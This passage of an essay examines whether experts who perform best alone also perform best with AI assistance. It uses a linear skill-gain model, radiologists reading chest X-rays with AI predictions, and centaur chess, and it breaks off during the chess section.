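# Why the strongest individual experts are not always the best partners for AI assistance

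## Solo skill, assisted performance and gain

Research on human–AI collaboration compares how well people do a task with help from an AI system, how well they do it without that help, and how well the AI does it alone. One practical question is which of several experts an organisation should pair with an AI. A hospital faces this question when it decides which radiologists will read scans with a diagnostic model, and an AI company faces it when it hires people to check a chatbot's answers. Choosing the experts who do the task best alone works only if they also do it best with AI, which may not be the case.

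Solo skill (*S*) is how well a person does a task without AI. Assisted performance (*T*) is how well the same person does it with AI. The gain (*G*) is *T* − *S*, and it can be negative. Nielsen's *AI Turns Competence into a Commodity* describes a 2025 trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 veteran programmers worked on software projects they had maintained for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The programmers were 19% slower with the tools.

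Whether assisted performance (*T*) or gain (*G*) should guide the choice depends on what the organisation wants. Suppose a strong analyst scores 90 alone and 92 with AI, while a weaker colleague scores 60 alone and 80 with AI. If both will keep working and only one can have the AI, the weaker analyst should get it, because their combined score is then 170 instead of 152. If only the assisted person's output will count, the stronger analyst should get it, because 92 is higher than 80. *T* should also guide the choice of who checks an AI's work, because only that person's assisted output counts.

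A positive gain means that a person does better with AI than alone, which is called augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish this from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. In one experiment they discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions with 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone was still more accurate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern on average in newer experiments with generative AI.

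In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice from an AI and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions into eight combinations by whether the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final answer were each right. The gain in accuracy is the share of cases in which a wrong first judgment became a right answer, minus the share in which a right first judgment became a wrong one. A doctor who is right 95% of the time can therefore gain at most 5 percentage points, compared with 40 for a doctor who is right 60% of the time. On any scale with a maximum score, experts will tend to gain less partly because they start closer to the maximum.

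Whether AI advice helps a given person depends partly on calibration, which is how well their confidence matches how often they are right. An overconfident person will reject good advice, and an underconfident person will give up correct answers. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Programmers in METR's study, for example, wrongly believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster.

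All this matters for how AI developers train and supervise their systems. A labeler is a person whose judgments become training or evaluation data for an AI. An overseer decides whether an AI's output is acceptable, and *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) mentions doctors and judges as domain experts who could fill the role. Both jobs get harder as AI systems produce longer and more complex work. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that the human is fast becoming the weak link, because errors people make under time pressure end up in the trained system. Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, often with AI help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both an older definition, from 2016, about making good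 use of limited human oversight and a 2022 definition about systems that may outperform their supervisors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also suggest covering a large number of outputs. *Comprehension Audits* reports no known, documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. If companies come to rely on them, overseers will work with AI, so an entrance test taken without AI will measure *S* even though the job depends on *T*.

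### A straight-line model

How far such a test would mislead depends on how the gain varies with solo skill. The simplest assumption is a straight line:

*G* = *a* + *bS* + *e*

The constant *a* moves everyone's gain up or down by the same amount. The slope *b* is the change in expected gain for each extra point of solo skill. The last term, *e*, covers everything else that makes one person gain more than another, from luck on the day to a knack for working with AI; it averages zero and has no relation to *S*. Since *T* is *S* plus *G*,

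*T* = *a* + (1 + *b*)*S* + *e*

If one person scores ten points higher than another when both work alone, they will on average score 10 × (1 + *b*) points higher when both use AI, where *b* is the slope of gain on solo score. Stroke researchers use the same algebra for patients' scores at the start and end of recovery. Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, point out that a line for the change and a line for the final score describe the same relationship, so the slope of one determines the slope of the other. Studies of who benefits from AI tend to report something like *b*, but anyone choosing a partner for the AI needs 1 + *b*, because it relates solo skill to performance with AI.

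If *b* is above 0, AI widens the gap between strong and weak performers. Brookings' *It was never the keyboard* cites trials in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI business mentor. Revenue rose 15% among owners who were already doing well and fell 8% among those who were struggling. If *b* is 0, everyone gains the same on average, so the gap doesn't change.

When the slope is between 0 and −1, the gap narrows but the stronger stay ahead on average. The slope would be −0.4, for example, if everyone's assisted work landed 40% of the way from their own level to the AI's. Several well-known results fall in this range. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants from the lower half of the skill range improved their work by 43% with GPT-4, and those from the upper half by 17%. Ethan Mollick, one of the experimenters, reported in One Useful Thing's *Everyone is above average*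 that the difference between the two halves shrank from 22% to 4%. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, likewise found that AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people without closing it.

When *b* = −1, solo skill has no effect on the assisted result. Nielsen's imaginary writers, Bob and Alice, show how this could happen. Bob writes at the 30th percentile of the profession, Alice at the 95th, and the AI at about the 80th. If both submit the AI's draft unchanged, their work is equally good, so Bob gains about 50 percentile points and Alice loses about 15. Alice's skill affects the result only if she edits the draft, as she does in Nielsen's example.

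Below −1, people who are better alone do worse with AI on average. An expert who ignores the AI still scores *S*, so this reversal requires either that weaker colleagues overtake that score or that experts' scores fall when they use AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) provides a loose illustration from a board game. Players who finished with more discs when they had AI help tended to finish with fewer when they did not (rank correlation −0.31, 97 players). However, they played the unassisted rounds after the assisted one, so relying on the AI may have hurt their later play, and the result is weak evidence about players who were strong to begin with.

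*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials in a university course, suggests in its review of earlier work what might determine the value of *b*. Gaps between weaker and stronger users narrowed where the AI supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good. Gaps widened, or people were harmed, where users had to decide for themselves what to accept. An overseer's whole job is deciding what to accept, which is a reason to be careful about applying results from office writing to oversight.

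### A worked example

How well *S* predicts *T* depends on the spread of *e* as well as on the slope. Suppose solo skill has a standard deviation of 4 points across a group of experts and *e* has one of 2. If *b* = −0.4, solo skill contributes a spread of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points to assisted performance, and everything else contributes 2 points. The correlation between *S* and *T* is then 2.4 / √(2.4² + 2²), or about 0.77, where 1 means that solo skill predicts assisted performance perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't help predict it.

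Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) describe a conversion, due to Dunlap, that makes a correlation easier to interpret. Assuming normal distributions, the stronger of two randomly chosen people when working alone is also the stronger with AI with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. A correlation of 0.77 gives about 78%. With *b* = −0.9, solo skill contributes only 0.4 points of spread, the correlation drops to about 0.20, and the stronger person stays ahead about 56% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The same calculation for other slopes gives the following.

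| Slope *b* | Correlation of *S* and *G* | Correlation of *S* and *T* | Stronger person stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 85% |
| −0.4 | −0.62 | 0.77 | 78% |
| −0.9 | −0.87 | 0.20 | 56% |
| −1 | −0.89 | 0 | 50% |
| −1.4 | −0.94 | −0.62 | 29% |

These percentages understate the effect of a large difference in skill because random pairs include many people of nearly equal skill. When two people are eight points (two standard deviations) apart, the stronger one stays ahead about 96% of the time with *b* = −0.4, but only about 61% of the time with *b* = −0.9.

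A weak correlation can also come from *e*. If *b* is 0, so that experts gain as much as anyone else on average, and the standard deviation of *e* rises from 2 to 20, the correlation between *S* and *T* is again about 0.20. But the choice of a partner for the AI now matters a great deal, because assisted scores vary widely. It hardly mattered with *b* = −0.9 and a small *e*, when everyone ended up within a few points of each other. Solo skill is a poor guide to the choice, and if some of the variation in assisted scores reflects a lasting trait of the person, an employer would want to measure that trait directly.

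### Three claims

The experiments on radiologists, chess players, forecasters, writers and people who check AI answers bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that experts gain less from AI, which means *b* is below 0. The second is that skill stops predicting assisted results, which means the correlation between *S* and *T* is close to 0. The third is that experts do worse than weaker colleagues when both use AI, which in the model requires *b* to be below −1.

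People often cite evidence that experts gain less as if it established the other two claims. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* urges caution in reading the experiments behind the popular story of AI as "the great equalizer", in which less skilled people benefited most. Nielsen compares AI to a forklift and says that once the machine does the lifting, "muscle stops predicting output". Most of the studies Nielsen then lists show larger gains for weaker workers, and elsewhere the same article claims only that AI has made skill a weaker predictor of quality. In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes a chief executive who expected to need only a fifth of the company's engineers within 18 months, and to hire them straight from high school. Mollick thought this was wrong, partly because jobs contain many tasks and AI is good at only some of them.

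A negative correlation between solo skill and gain is compatible with solo skill predicting assisted performance very well or not at all. If *S* and *T* are unrelated but have the same spread, the correlation between *S* and *G* is about −0.71, which critics in the stroke debate used to argue that such correlations can be meaningless. But the model with *b* = −0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.6 for *e* also gives −0.71, and there solo skill predicts assisted performance very well, with a correlation of 0.83. A strong link between starting point and change need not be an artefact either. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) simulate patients who really do converge. Their starting scores predict how much they will recover but not where they will end up.

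Experts who do worse with AI may still outperform novices who do better with it. Nielsen cites an experiment in which law students at the top of the class did slightly worse on exam questions with GPT-4, while those at the bottom improved a great deal. If a top student fell from 95 to 90 and a weaker one rose from 50 to 80, the top student would still be ahead. To test whether solo skill still predicts assisted results or the ranking has reversed, researchers need to compare each person's score with AI to the same person's score without it. The solo test must also be long enough to be reliable, because regression to the mean on a noisy test makes high scorers seem to gain less than they do.

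## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions

An experiment on chest X-rays allows this comparison for 227 professional radiologists. To learn whether AI should advise radiologists or take over some of their cases, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had radiologists read past cases both with and without an AI's predictions. The team also released the data as Collab-CXR, which Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, describe as the largest known dataset in radiology for comparing people working with AI to people or AI alone. Researchers later used it in two studies of which radiologists benefit from AI assistance.

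The 324 cases came from Stanford's hospitals. Each included a chest X-ray and a clinical history, which consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. In the four conditions, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. It used only the image, and gave a probability for each finding on a list, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. The radiologists used a slider to give their own probability for each finding. Before starting, they all read about the AI's track record and looked at 50 example cases with its output.

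The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 cases each, 15 per condition, and never saw the same patient's case twice. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, the remaining 35 read 50 cases without AI and then the same 50 with it. The first version rules out any effect of memory, but it can't show how AI changes a radiologist's reading of a given case. The third can show this, but it can't separate the effect of the AI from that of reading the case a second time.

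Most chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly when someone suspects a problem. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years of experience, to read all 324 cases, and averaged the probabilities they gave for each finding. A finding counts as present if the average is above 50%. "Accuracy" in these studies means agreement with that panel, so a radiologist who noticed something that all five specialists missed would score lower for it. Agarwal and colleagues tried several other ways of building the standard and got similar results.

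### How radiologists weighed the AI's predictions

The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Agarwal and colleagues compared readers by AUROC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random case with the finding than to a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistically optimal mix of the radiologist's own judgment and the AI's prediction would have scored 0.88.

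Radiologists did not get this benefit. On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not bring them closer to the panel, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from it by 4%. The predictions did influence them, moving their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but the help in some cases and the harm in others cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction fell in the uncertain middle range. The AI also helped when the radiologist, reading without it, had been unsure, and hurt when the radiologist had been highly confident that a finding was absent.

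To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

final odds = (own odds)^*w* × (AI's likelihood ratio)^*v*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the AI's prediction is if the finding is present than if it is absent. A radiologist who weighs both sources correctly has *w* = *v* = 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present (odds of 1:4), and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4. The correct final odds are 1:1, or 50%. With *v* = ½, the radiologist only doubles the odds to 1:2, or about 33%.

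In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Automation neglect alone can't explain why AI made some readings worse, because even too small an adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. The harm came from radiologists also treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Given both mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

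### Who gained

An average effect near zero could hide large gains for some radiologists and large losses for others. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for these differences among 140 of the radiologists, across 15 findings. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's average probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, and gain as the drop in error when the radiologist had the AI. After a correction that pulls noisy individual estimates towards the average, gains ran from −1.295 to 1.440 points. The half of the radiologists with the larger gains improved by 0.472 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.357. There was therefore real variation between radiologists that a good predictor could have detected.

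Experience, specialty and prior use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would gain more from AI assistance. Radiologists with six years of experience or less gained 0.204 points, and those with more experience lost 0.002, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.38). Specialists in chest radiology gained 0.121 and non-specialists 0.066. Those who had used AI tools before gained 0.138, while those who hadn't lost 0.057, which chance could also easily produce. When Yu and colleagues combined all three characteristics to predict who would gain more, the group with the higher predicted gain gained slightly less than the other.

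Radiologists' skill on the task itself was little better as a predictor of how much they gained from AI. In Yu and colleagues' supplementary tables, each extra point of unassisted error was associated with 0.077 points more gain (95% confidence interval −0.097 to 0.251). In the straight-line model of gain and solo skill, *b* is therefore about −0.08, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

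The AI's accuracy on the case mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the panel's, radiologists improved by 0.679 points. In the rare cases when it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by almost 17 points. They evidently could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

### Regression to the mean and split sampling

A more obvious analysis of the same data makes weaker radiologists appear to gain much more than stronger ones. As a demonstration, Yu and colleagues computed each radiologist's unassisted error over all the cases, subtracted the assisted error to get the gain, and tested whether the gain rose with unassisted error. The slope was 0.357 (*p* < 0.001). They call this association "hallucinated" because most of it comes from using the same unassisted readings to calculate both the error and the gain.

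To see why, write a radiologist's measured unassisted error as *u* + *n*, where *u* is the true long-run error and *n* is luck, such as a batch of unusually hard cases or a lapse of attention. The measured gain is then (*u* + *n*) − (*a* + *m*), where *a* and *m* are the true error and the luck with AI. The same *n* appears in the measure of skill and in the measure of gain. A radiologist who had bad luck without AI therefore looks weak, and then seems to improve with AI because the bad luck doesn't repeat itself. A radiologist who had good luck looks strong and seems to get worse. This is regression to the mean, and it bends the slope upwards:

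measured slope = [Cov(*u* − *a*, *u*) + Var(*n*)] / [Var(*u*) + Var(*n*)]

Here Var is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. If an AI changes nothing, *a* = *u* for everyone. In that case, if true error has a variance of 4 and luck has a variance of 1, the correct slope is 0 but the measured slope is 1/5, or 0.2, so the AI would seem to help weaker radiologists and harm stronger ones.

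Split sampling removes the problem by measuring skill and gain on different cases. For each case, Yu and colleagues computed the gain on that case and the radiologist's unassisted error on all the others. Luck on one case is independent of luck on the rest, so Var(*n*) drops out of the numerator. In the example, the slope becomes 0, the correct value.

Var(*n*) is still in the bottom of the fraction, so it makes any real slope look flatter than it is. If the true slope in the example were 0.25, the top would be 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the bottom would be 5, which gives 0.2. Dividing by the share of the measured variance that reflects real differences between radiologists, here 4/5, brings the slope back to 0.25. With both this correction and split sampling, the radiologists' slope was 0.077. The 0.357 figure includes this correction but not split sampling. Even a true slope of 0.357 would imply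 only that AI narrows the gap, because a reversal requires a slope above 1 when skill is measured as error.

### Accuracy and calibration together

Solo skill might still matter in combination with calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online looked at photographs and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. Those who were less accurate alone gained more from AI, and among equally accurate people, those who were better calibrated gained more. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), by Martin, one of the experimenters, uses all 227 radiologists in Collab-CXR to test whether experts show the same pattern.

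Martin turned each probability into a yes-or-no answer, with a cut-off at 50%, and counted the answer as correct if it agreed with the panel's. Confidence is the probability a radiologist gave to the chosen answer, so both a 10% and a 90% count as 90% confident. Calibration is then

*C* = −|average confidence − average accuracy|

A radiologist who is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 96% has a calibration of −6 points, where 0 is best. Like Yu and colleagues, Martin computed both traits from cases other than the one used to measure the gain.

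Radiologists' average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. When the analysis included only accuracy without AI, radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.339 points less on average, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). When the analysis also included calibration, radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.685 points less on average (*p* = 0.005), and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.493 points more (*p* = 0.026).

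The accuracy coefficient doubles because accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated. The change implies a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration. Accurate radiologists have less room to improve but are better at judging when to trust themselves, and these effects partly cancel unless the analysis separates them. For the same reason, calibration analyzed on its own had no relation to gain (−0.009).

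These results are less firm than they look from the headline *p*-values. Each result has the same direction in every subsample, but the calibration result in particular is often indistinguishable from zero.

| Sample | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All 227 radiologists | −0.685 (*p* = 0.005) | +0.493 (*p* = 0.026) |
| Different cases with and without AI (159) | −0.748 (*p* = 0.061) | +0.481 (*p* = 0.174) |
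| Same cases, two weeks or more apart (33) | −0.412 (*p* = 0.004) | +0.153 (*p* = 0.302) |
| Same cases, AI on the second reading (35) | −0.697 (*p* = 0.052) | +0.812 (*p* = 0.009) |
| Approximate sample of Yu and colleagues (140) | −0.431 (*p* = 0.195) | +0.337 (*p* = 0.246) |
| Readings without clinical history | −0.908 (*p* = 0.009) | +0.636 (*p* = 0.063) |
| Readings with clinical history | −0.509 (*p* = 0.032) | +0.263 (*p* = 0.239) |

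The last row is the closest to ordinary practice, because radiologists normally have some clinical history, and its calibration effect is about half the size of the main estimate. Martin did not preregister the analysis, so the result could more easily come from a lucky choice of method. A standard alternative measure of calibration, based on whether, for example, findings rated at 30% are present 30% of the time, also gave a weaker result (+0.363, *p* = 0.238).

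The formula also may not measure self-knowledge. If a radiologist is overconfident, *C* is simply accuracy minus confidence, so of two equally accurate and overconfident radiologists, the less confident one is better calibrated. Less confident people may gain more just because they listen to the AI more. Martin also tested the signed difference, confidence minus accuracy, which should predict gain better than *C* if only low confidence mattered. It predicted gain less well (*p* = 0.121), which is mild evidence that calibration itself matters.

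An experiment that changes people's calibration is better evidence of cause and effect. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers helped some participants calibrate their confidence. These participants ended up more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time, while participants without this help did not. When they disagreed with the AI, the calibrated participants were also more likely to choose the answer given with higher confidence. However, they were already 78% accurate before seeing the AI's advice, so better use of the advice explains only part of their success.

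### Could AI reverse the ranking?

Yu and colleagues also tested directly whether the best readers without AI are still the best with it. They compared each radiologist's error with AI to the same radiologist's error without it, again on separate cases. Radiologists who were better alone were clearly better with AI too. The slope was 0.749 (confidence interval 0.570 to 0.929), whereas a reversed ranking would have produced a negative slope.

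With perfect measurement, this slope and the slope for gain would add up to 1. They add up to about 0.83, so neither is exact. Together they place *b* at roughly −0.08 to −0.25, far from −1, the value at which solo skill stops mattering.

The radiologists' gains from AI also varied less than their skill. The middle half of the radiologists spanned 0.797 points of gain and 1.951 points of unassisted error, a range more than twice as wide. Under the straight-line model with normal distributions, these spreads imply a correlation of about 0.92 between unassisted and assisted performance. The better of two randomly chosen radiologists would still be better with AI about 87% of the time. Yu and colleagues say that gains of this size could substantially change how radiologists compare with their peers, which is true of radiologists whose unassisted performance is similar. But the largest gain and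 the largest loss are only 2.7 points apart, while the best and worst unassisted errors differ by 8.1 points.

Martin's figure of −0.685 is the change in gain per standard deviation of accuracy, so it could reverse the ranking only if a standard deviation were smaller than 0.685 percentage points. Martin does not report the standard deviation, but Yu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. The panel judged a finding to be present in about 6% of all combinations of case and finding. Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of specificity (how often a radiologist is right when the finding is absent), with a weight of about 94%, and sensitivity (how often when it is present), with a weight of about 6%. The middle half of radiologists spanned 4.0 points of specificity and 15.3 of sensitivity, which would mean standard deviations of about 3 and 11 points if both were normally distributed.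 After weighting, these become about 2.8 and 0.7 points. Even if radiologists with high specificity always had low sensitivity, accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, well above 0.685.

That puts *b* at about −0.3 for radiologists with equal calibration. If a hospital ranks radiologists by accuracy alone, the relevant coefficient is −0.339 and *b* is closer to −0.15. If a standard deviation of accuracy is 2.5 points, it is still worth about 1.8 points once everyone has the AI, while a standard deviation of calibration is worth 0.5. A radiologist who is one standard deviation less accurate than a colleague would therefore need to be almost four standard deviations better calibrated to catch up.

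Because the panel judged only about 6% of findings to be present, someone who called every finding absent would agree with it about 94% of the time, more often than the average radiologist. High accuracy here therefore partly reflects a reluctance to report findings. Calling more findings absent does not in itself raise a radiologist's AUROC, however, and Yu and colleagues found that radiologists with a higher AUROC when working alone also had a higher one with AI.

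For three individual findings, radiologists who were more accurate alone did not seem to be more accurate with AI. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the slope between unassisted and assisted error was −0.117, with an interval from −0.651 to 0.418. This was a poor test, because only about 30% of the measured variation in skill on atelectasis reflected real differences between radiologists. The other two findings, a collapsed lung caused by escaped air and a shoulder fracture, almost never occurred in the cases.

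The ranking may have persisted partly because the AI had so little influence. Radiologists moved less than a fifth of the way towards its predictions, which left most of the differences between radiologists in place. If they had all copied the AI's probabilities, *b* would have been −1. CheXpert also dates from 2019 and gave probabilities without explanations. A more accurate system, or one that radiologists trusted more, could reduce the differences further.

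### Less experienced readers and wrong advice

Reviews of other imaging studies do find that AI helps less experienced readers more. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which the same readers looked for cancer with and without AI. Readers with less than five years of experience detected 62% of cancers alone and 77% with AI. For those with ten years or more, the detection rate rose from 77% to 85%. The gap shrank from 15 points to 8, which corresponds to a *b* of about −0.5 if experience stands in for skill. In one of the pooled studies, which had 18 readers, the least experienced group reached about the same sensitivity as the most experienced.

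Regression to the mean can't explain this pattern, because luck on the test doesn't affect a reader's years of experience. But only 13 studies reported results for individual readers, and many of those had a single reader in an experience group. The confidence intervals for the groups also overlap widely.

Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026) reach a similar conclusion about broken bones in *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a narrative review that does not pool results across studies. Trainees, junior doctors and emergency physicians generally gained most from AI assistance, and the gap between them and expert readers narrowed but did not disappear.

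The disagreement with Yu and colleagues may be due to who took part. The reviews include students, trainees and doctors from other specialties, whereas Agarwal and colleagues recruited working radiologists. The difference between a trainee and a specialist is larger than most differences among specialists, and easier to detect. The AI tools also differed. Many of those in the cancer studies marked the suspicious area on the image, which probably helps a beginner more than a percentage alone. Both reviews support the claim that experts gain less, but neither found that novices overtake them.

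Averages like these also depend on how often the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. With correct suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly and very experienced ones about 82%. With wrong suggestions, those figures fell to about 20% and about 46%, respectively.

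Experience therefore made a large difference when the AI's advice was wrong but almost none when it was right. At these rates, if the AI were right 70% of the time, the inexperienced would score about 62% overall and the very experienced about 71%. If it were right 95% of the time, they would score about 77% and 80%. The experts' overall lead shrinks as the AI improves, but they may keep the same advantage on the cases it gets wrong. Even so, the very experienced failed on more than half of those cases.

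Early evidence suggests that the same holds for written advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a South Korean study by Song and colleagues in which 10 readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with diagnostic suggestions and explanations from a large language model. The researchers think expertise may protect readers against persuasive but wrong explanations, though ten readers are too few to confirm this.

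## Chess players who may consult an engine

The radiologists moved only a little towards the AI's predictions, so their own skill still largely determined the result. Chess players with access to an AI rely on it much more. In centaur (or freestyle) chess, players may consult chess programs, called engines, throughout a game, but a person makes the final choice of move. Many centaur players also compete without engines, so researchers can compare the same people's results with and without AI.

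A player's Elo rating is an estimate of playing strength based on past results. As Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, explain, club players usually have ratings between 1,200 and 1,800, masters start at about 2,200 and grandmasters at about 2,500. Counting a win as 1 point and a draw as half a point, a player whose rating is *d* points below the opponent's should score on average

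1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game. That is about 0.24 for a player rated 200 points lower, and 0.003 for one rated 1,000 points lower.

The former world champion Garry Kasparov invented a form of centaur chess in the 1990s. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in which both players had an engine. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 without engines a month earlier. He thought the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games between two of the world's best players are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that an engine narrows gaps in skill.

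### The 2005 freestyle tournament

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, playing as ZackS, won the first PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament in 2005. Entrants played over the internet and could use any help they liked, including several computers or a grandmaster. The ZackS players, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had US ratings of 1,685 and just under 1,400. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the other three semi-finalists were grandmasters. In the final, ZackS beat one of them, Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2,600.

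Powerful hardware did not decide the event either. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals. One played without human involvement and scored 3.5 out of 8. The other had a human helper and scored 4, but its developers had installed it two days before the event and had not fully tested it.

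Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (Stephen and Cramton, 2005) is the winners' own account of their process. They used three ordinary PCs and usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from moves that several engines agreed on. Each then explored different continuations, and they compared the promising ones across engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They had studied how each engine evaluates different types of position, and they watched for consequences beyond the engines' search depth.

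They also prepared thoroughly. They won the final 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws. The win came from an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of games on the server, and he had found the key move months earlier in a correspondence game. Later in the winning game, the pair rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first, because another move would force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square.

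The tournament proves that someone with a low Elo rating can win at centaur chess. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, since ZackS finished a full point ahead of everyone else in both the qualifier and the main stage. ChessBase reported that Cramton also qualified for the final of the eighth tournament in the series. But one surprising winner is not enough to show that weaker players generally do better with engines, and grandmasters took the next three places.

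Kasparov's explanation is also hard to test, because nobody measured the quality of the other teams' processes. The main evidence that the grandmasters had an inferior process is that they lost. The winners were also weak only at unassisted chess. During the event, Stephen told ChessBase that the main qualification for competing was having played over 10,000 engine games on the server.

### Did people improve on their engines?

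If a centaur's human partner adds nothing, it hardly matters who that partner is. Tournament results are a poor guide to this, because each event has few games and the opponents vary. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, therefore estimates ratings from the quality of individual moves. A strong engine evaluates the possible moves in each position, and a statistical model describes how readily the players choose inferior ones. The model then predicts the average error that such players would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games, so that nobody gets a high rating just for reaching easy positions. Regan used games between people with known Elo ratings to convert error, measured in scaled units of a pawn, into a rating:

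rating = 3571 − 15413 × average error

An average error of 0.057, for instance, corresponds to a rating of about 2,690.

Regan and colleagues used this method on three freestyle finals from 2007 and 2008. The centaurs' moves had a rating of 3,106, compared with 2,985 for leading engines playing alone in the same period. A lead of 121 points means an expected score of about 67%. However, the engines' games tended to last longer, and when the researchers left out the moves after move 60, the lead fell to 56 points, or an expected score of 58%.

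Even the smaller lead is uncertain. Regan fitted the conversion to people rated between 2,200 and 2,700, so ratings above 3,000 are extrapolations. Many freestyle teams had also used earlier versions of Rybka, the engine used to evaluate the moves, which could have inflated their ratings. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish instead. Centaurs produced 42 of the 50 performances from 2005 to 2008 that most often matched Stockfish's top move, but engines alone had a slightly lower average error. Many of those engines had more thinking time than the centaurs. People probably improved on their engines in those years, but not by much.

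### The same players with and without engines

Testing whether stronger chess players made better centaurs (players who may consult an engine) requires data on many players. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) uses the records of all official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017. In engine tournaments, people choose an engine, adjust its settings and prepare its databases, but the engine plays alone. The researchers identified 112 participants who belonged to the international chess federation and added their ordinary tournament games since 2000. The main models cover 4,929 ordinary games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games.

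In ordinary games, a player rated one standard deviation (183 points) higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In centaur games, where players may consult an engine, a higher rating had no detectable effect on winning. Krakowski and colleagues conclude that engines made traditional chess skill obsolete.

The full results suggest that chess skill still helped a little. The coefficients below show how much each extra Elo point changed the log odds of a win or a loss, each compared with a draw.

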